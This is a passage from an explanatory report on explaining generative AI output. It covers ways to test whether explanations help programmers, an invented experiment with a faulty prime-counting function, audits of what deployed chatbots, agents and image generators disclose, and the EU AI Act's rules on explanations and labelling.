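**Predicting.** The evaluator can ask the programmer to predict what the function will print for a certain number, or what the tool will do with a changed request. For the second, the evaluator could take the original, reworded and clarified requests from the earlier example and ask how many of 20 functions generated from each will count primes. A programmer who expects the rewording to help as much as the clarification hasn't learned what was wrong with the request.

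**Finding a planted error.** The evaluator shows users several outputs, some with a deliberate mistake and some without. In text, the mistake could be a false claim in a summary. The set must include correct outputs because otherwise a user who rejects everything would get full marks.

In a **repair** task, the programmer corrects the function or the request, and hidden tests show whether the new version works. This is closest to real work, but people can sometimes repair code by trial and error without understanding it. A second, similar task without an explanation would show whether they had learned anything they could reuse.

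All three need a comparison group that gets no explanation, since a good programmer can often find the fault just by reading the code. In Furby and colleagues' blackjack study, the comparison group saw only a program's suggestions. With the more accurate program, this group chose the best move 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for people who saw the facts behind each suggestion. With the less accurate program, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%.

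The researchers report p = 0.042 for the overall difference, using a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain. Some players could also change the facts and see how the suggestion changed, but using this feature did not clearly improve accuracy.

Comparing people's decisions with the correct answers can also reveal misplaced trust. The skin specialists agreed with the program's first diagnosis 77.5% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the images. They must therefore have accepted some wrong diagnoses, which cannot be seen from their SCS score of 0.68.

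### A test for the prime function

Suppose the company wants to test a true but long line-by-line commentary on the prime function. It recruits 300 programmers and randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. All of them see the request and the prime function, along with a second function that does exactly what its own request specified.

One group sees only the code. Another also gets the line-by-line commentary. The third gets the earlier false description of the function as keeping a running total of the primes. Both groups with explanations get a true one for the second function. All the groups have the same total time, including reading time.

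The programmers first judge whether each function does what its request asked for, without running the code. This step must come first because asking what the prime function prints for 10 might draw attention to the fault. They then predict that output, estimate how well the three versions of the request will do, and try to repair the function. Finally, they fill in the reworded questionnaire, and the company tells the third group that its description was false.

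Before the test starts, the company chooses its main measure, the share of people who reject the prime function and accept the other one. Someone who guesses both answers has a 25% chance of succeeding. The company also decides that the commentary is worth including only if it raises the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. If 40% succeed with the code alone, the company needs 100 people in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%.

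The results might look like this:

| Result (invented) | Code only | True commentary | False description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both functions | 40 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Correct prediction for 10 | 48 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Average questionnaire score | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The commentary has failed, because even the top of the 95% interval for its effect is below the 20-point gain that the company wanted. Four more people in 100 succeeded with it, and the interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 18. If 52 people had succeeded instead of 44, the interval would have run from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 26, and the company would have needed a larger test to decide.

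If the company had used only the questionnaire, it would have considered both the commentary and the false description successful. But the false description did harm, because 18 fewer people judged both functions correctly with it than with no explanation. Explaining the function may still be useful, even though the commentary failed. Perhaps most people gave up halfway through the commentary, in which case the company could repeat the test with a single sentence, "This tests one number and never counts."

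People in such a test may look for errors more carefully than they would at work because they know they are in an experiment. A result for one function may not hold for others, so a full study should include several functions with different faults.

If nearly all participants can spot the fault unaided, no explanation can improve their results much. Beginners have more to gain, but Wang's news experiment suggested that they may also learn less from an explanation. The company should therefore recruit enough beginners and enough experienced programmers to analyse them separately. At 100 people per group, that would mean 600 participants instead of 300.

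## Checking what deployed generative tools explain

The programmers in that invented test saw an explanation because the company chose to write one. Users of real products get whatever explanations the makers have built in. Several recent audits use screenshots, company documents and surveys to describe parts of these explanations, but none covers everything that users ask about.

### What the audits found

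The most detailed check, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, as of 31 December 2025. Ten agents showed their reasoning and a detailed record of their actions. Six showed a summary of their reasoning but no details of the tools they had used. Twelve had no way to monitor usage, or only notified users when they reached a limit.

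Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, websites and demos, and didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The entries may therefore omit features that companies have built but don't describe in public. For many of the business platforms, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer could follow an individual run.

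How much reasoning a chatbot shows depends on who makes it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compared six companies in March 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed users a summary of the reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, which all publish open-weight models, showed all of it.

Source links are now standard in chatbots. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chatbots 30 questions in July 2025 and found in-text links in all nine. Seven also showed a preview when the user hovered over a link. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer, and DeepSeek averaged 2.1.

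Researchers have studied labels more than explanations for image generators. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used generators and found that 38% had adequate watermarks (signals embedded in a picture to identify it as AI-made) and 8% had adequate labels for deepfakes.

Training data is one of the subjects on which developers disclose least, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores them on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers tightened several criteria and scored some companies for the first time, including Midjourney and DeepSeek. But IBM scored 95, according to Stanford HAI's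 *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, so companies can disclose far more than most do, and the low average is at least partly their choice.

### What users think they have

A feature doesn't help people who don't know about it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 ordinary users, 94 people who build AI or put it into products, and 56 policymakers, conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. Participants rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations and independent audits, and said whether a tool they had used recently or used regularly offered each one.

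Users and builders considered the features about equally important, with average ratings of 82 and 84 out of 100. But users reported that a feature was available 47% of the time, while builders reported 65%. Only 28% of users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders.

For each feature, Smith and colleagues subtracted the percentage of people who said they had it from its importance rating. The gap for confidence marks, which show how certain a system is about its output, was 55 points among users and about 30 in the other two groups. A difference between a rating and a percentage has no obvious meaning, so the gap is more useful for comparing features than for judging how bad the shortage is. Smith and colleagues also left out people who answered "I don't know", who were 112 of the 400 participants for training-data information.

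The survey measures what people noticed, which can differ from what the product contains. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of users said privacy information was available. Nearly every commercial tool has a privacy policy, so many of the other users had probably never found it.

### Eight features in four kinds of product

The table combines these findings with a few from earlier work, including the OLMo tool that matches answers to training data. Some of the products have changed since the researchers examined them. A dash means the findings don't settle the matter.

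| Feature | Chatbots | Agents, including coding agents | Image generators | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source links | In all nine tested | – | – | OLMo can show matching training documents |
| Visible reasoning | Summary in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | With actions in 10 of 30; summary only in 6 | – | Full text in DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral |
| Uncertainty marks | Largest shortage that users report | – | – | – |
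| Alternative outputs | By asking again | By asking again | Several pictures at once in Midjourney and Stable Diffusion (2023) | By asking again |
| Which part of the prompt mattered | Only the model's own account, if the user asks | – | – | Through research tools, for users who can run them |
| Training data | Little disclosed | Depends on the underlying model | Little disclosed | Published for OLMo, but not for most models |
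| Stated limitations | In separate documents | Separate document about the agent for 4 of 30 | – | – |
| Log of actions | – | Detailed in 10 of 30; some coding agents also ask before editing files or running commands | Not applicable to a single picture | – |

The dashes are most common for image generators. The audit of 50 generators shows how many label their pictures, but an illustrator who asked for a rabbit with a carrot and got only the rabbit needs to know how to reword the prompt.

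Help with the prompt is what these tools most clearly lack, although questions about input were the most common in the workshops that Sun and colleagues held with software engineers. None of the audits reports a product that tests which words in the prompt mattered and shows the result. A user can ask the chatbot which words mattered, but its answer may not be accurate. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes researchers asking ChatGPT to recommend activities for a visit to a city and then to explain its recommendations. It did better than they had expected, but they found no information on what OpenAI had done, if anything, to make sure that the explanations reflected the actual reasons. Even a fluent answer is therefore a guess that the user still has to test.

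Companies also describe a model's tests, limitations and risks in documents called system cards or model cards, but these are hard to find. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of builders. Users who knew about them also found them less useful than builders did.

Stating a tool's limits matters most when the stakes are high. Smith and colleagues asked participants to choose the three most useful features for different situations. For an everyday task, 12% chose a statement of what the tool should and shouldn't be used for, compared with 44% for a health question. Someone with a health question is unlikely to look for a long technical document first, so the limits should appear next to the answer.

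A label saying that AI made a picture is useful because it can stop viewers from mistaking a fake for a photograph, but it doesn't explain the picture. The person who typed the prompt already knows that AI made it. Counting such labels as explanation features would make image generators look more explainable than they are.

### What a programmer could find out today

The earlier list of five questions about the prime function shows how far current features would get a programmer.

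| Question | Closest current feature | What the programmer would learn |
|---|---|---|
| What does the function do with the number I type? | A description from the tool, on request | Probably the right answer, but only running the code confirms it |
| What should I write to get a function that counts? | A reworded request from the tool | A suggestion to try several times |
| Which numbers has anyone tried, and what did it print? | A log that includes test runs | The answer, if the agent ran any tests |
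| Did my wording or something in the project's files lead to this? | A log of the files the agent read | That the agent read the old note, but not that the note caused the fault |
| Can I make the tool ask me when a request has two meanings? | A standing instruction to ask first | Whether it works, after a few ambiguous requests |

The log is the most valuable of these features because the programmer can't easily reconstruct it, yet only a third of the agents in the index had a detailed one.

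### The design principles of 2023

Weisz and colleagues proposed seven principles for designing generative tools in 2023. Six are to plan for multiple outputs, imperfect outputs, exploration, human control, explanations and users' mental models (their ideas of how the tool works). The seventh is to guard against harm.

Products have made the most visible progress on control. According to Staufer and colleagues, 20 of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four browser agents ask for approval before risky steps such as payments. But control is of limited use without an explanation, because a programmer approving a change to a file needs to know what the change does.

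Deployed tools are further behind in showing users where output may be imperfect. Weisz and colleagues recommend marking the parts of an output that may need a person's review. They describe an experiment with translated code in which a tool highlighted the tokens that the model was least confident about. The highlights helped people find possible errors and understand that the model selects each token by probability from several alternatives. Yet confidence marks are what users in the survey most lacked.

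Weisz and colleagues warn that a model's confidence may not indicate the quality of its output. Every line of the prime function, for example, is a standard way to test for a prime, so the model could be highly confident in all of them. If a tool then left the function unmarked, the programmer might trust it more.

Multiple outputs could work better for this fault. Image generators already offered several pictures at once in 2023, while GitHub Copilot typically offered a single piece of code. Suppose again that 40% of the functions from the original request count primes, and that all the others test a single number. If the tool generated two functions, the chance of getting one of each would be

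2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%.

The tool could run both functions with an input of 10 and show that one prints 4 and the other prints "Not prime". The programmer would then see that the request could be read in two ways. This takes only one extra function and a test, and the programmer doesn't need to understand probabilities. In the other 52% of cases the two functions would agree, but in most of those both would be wrong, so agreement wouldn't be a good sign that the code is correct.

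Weisz and colleagues say their principles still need testing in real settings, so a product that doesn't follow one of them isn't necessarily badly designed.

### Why companies leave explanations out

Schneider gives two reasons for companies to hold back, cost and security. Part of the cost is the risk that competitors will copy a model by training on its outputs. Researchers trained the Alpaca model on data from one of OpenAI's models, so they didn't have to collect that data from people. Such data is even more valuable when it includes step-by-step reasoning.

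This fits the pattern of which companies show their models' full reasoning. The three that show only summaries keep their best models closed, while the three that show everything publish models that anyone can download, and so have less to protect. According to *When the Chain Breaks*, summaries are also meant to spare users too much text and to limit leaks of sensitive material. None of these motives explains why a tool would leave out a list of the files it had read. The files belong to the user, and a list of their names would be almost useless for training a competing model.

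The security argument is strongest when the user and the operator want different things. Schneider describes an experiment in which people negotiating prices with a language model asked for its decision criteria and used the answers to get better deals. A shop that uses a chatbot to negotiate therefore has good reason to limit what the chatbot reveals. A company selling a coding tool has no such conflict with a programmer who wants to know why the function doesn't count.

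Many companies also can't look inside the model they use, so they can't produce an attribution graph for it. Nearly all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of their makers rent these from another company. Business platforms have an additional problem, because the platform's maker doesn't know every way customers will use it, and the customers can't inspect the model. But a company can still record which tools its software called, and can test a prompt by changing words and running it again.

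Running it again costs money, though, and few companies would pay for hundreds of runs to explain one answer. *Explainable Generative AI* found high computing costs to be a persistent problem across the research it reviewed. Product teams also have few proven designs to copy. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on explaining AI relies on researchers' intuition about what makes a good explanation, which leaves a gap between their methods and real use.

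Demand for explanations is harder to judge because people ask for them and then ignore them. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 72% of users put sources among the three most useful features for an everyday question. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), participants were asked how to deal with made-up answers; 20% suggested consistent source citations and 16% clear warnings. Several wanted a score showing how confident the system was.

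But Ouyang and Narechania watched 12 students use the nine chatbots and found that they rarely looked at the references. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. The students had been asked to judge whether the answers were accurate, so they had more reason to check than most people do. Even so, their average satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5 for most systems.

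Twelve students are too few to show how billions of people behave, and the rates might be higher for answers with serious consequences. Still, such numbers give a product manager little commercial reason to spend money on better links. But hovering was more common than clicking, which may suggest that people will check when it takes a second, and that companies should put the supporting passage in the preview.

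Some legal scholars doubt that explanations would help even if companies provided them. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, ask why the law makes people give reasons. One answer is that officials or judges who must justify a decision will think about it more carefully. A model doesn't worry about how others will see its decisions, so this benefit disappears. Another is that reasons help the person affected to challenge the decision, but the scholars think that current explanation methods do little for this either. The methods can be good at making people trust the system, which a company could abuse.

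This objection is serious against a reassuring paragraph under the prime function. The false description in the invented test would increase trust in just this way. The objection is much weaker against a log or a comparison of two outputs, because a programmer can use these to find a fault without trusting anyone's account of it.

Cost and low use together probably explain why no audit reports a product whose help on prompts has been tested, and fear of copying helps explain why tools show summaries of their reasoning. None of these reasons is a good excuse for hiding a tool's limitations in a document that most users have never heard of, or for leaving out a record that the software could easily keep, because fixing either would cost little.

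### What the law requires

European law's rules for explaining decisions and its rules for labelling generated content have different purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law of that name, says the law is needed partly because it is difficult to find out why an AI system made a decision. The guide lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses.

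Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If that person asks, the organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For the refused loan, the bank would have to give the explanation, even if another company had built its model.

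It is less clear when people can use this right. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that these dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

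Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027. Loan applicants don't have to wait for this to be settled, because the Court of Justice's ruling on the refused phone contract rests on data-protection law, which is already in force.

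The United States has no general equivalent, but the credit rules described earlier require lenders to give their principal reasons for refusing credit. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also point to American duties to give reasons or information in rental housing and employment. All of these rules concern decisions about a person.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out the duties for generated content. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to both the companies that make AI and those that use it. Makers must mark generated content so that software can detect it, and users must disclose deepfakes. Makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

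About 190 signatories of a code of practice have promised to provide tools for detecting the marks, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). But Article 50 doesn't require the marks to be tested by a common method or independently audited, and it lets the companies control the only tools that can detect them. People may therefore have to trust a company even about whether its system made a text.

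The prime function isn't a decision about a person, so nobody has a right under Article 86 to learn why it tests a single number. If the rules on marking cover it, the programmer would learn from the mark only that the code came from the tool they had just used. The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary of trillions of tokens is too coarse to trace one loop to its source.

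The rules for decisions can apply to a generated text if somebody uses it to make a decision. Suppose a recruiter has a language model summarise job applications, and one summary leaves out the qualification that the job requires. The recruiter reads only the summary and rejects the applicant. If the law treats this as a high-risk use, the applicant could ask what part the system played, and the employer would have to say that the decision relied on its summary. That might be enough for the applicant to discover the mistake and contest the rejection. It would not necessarily explain why the model left out the qualification, and the employer, who doesn't control the model, may be unable to find out.
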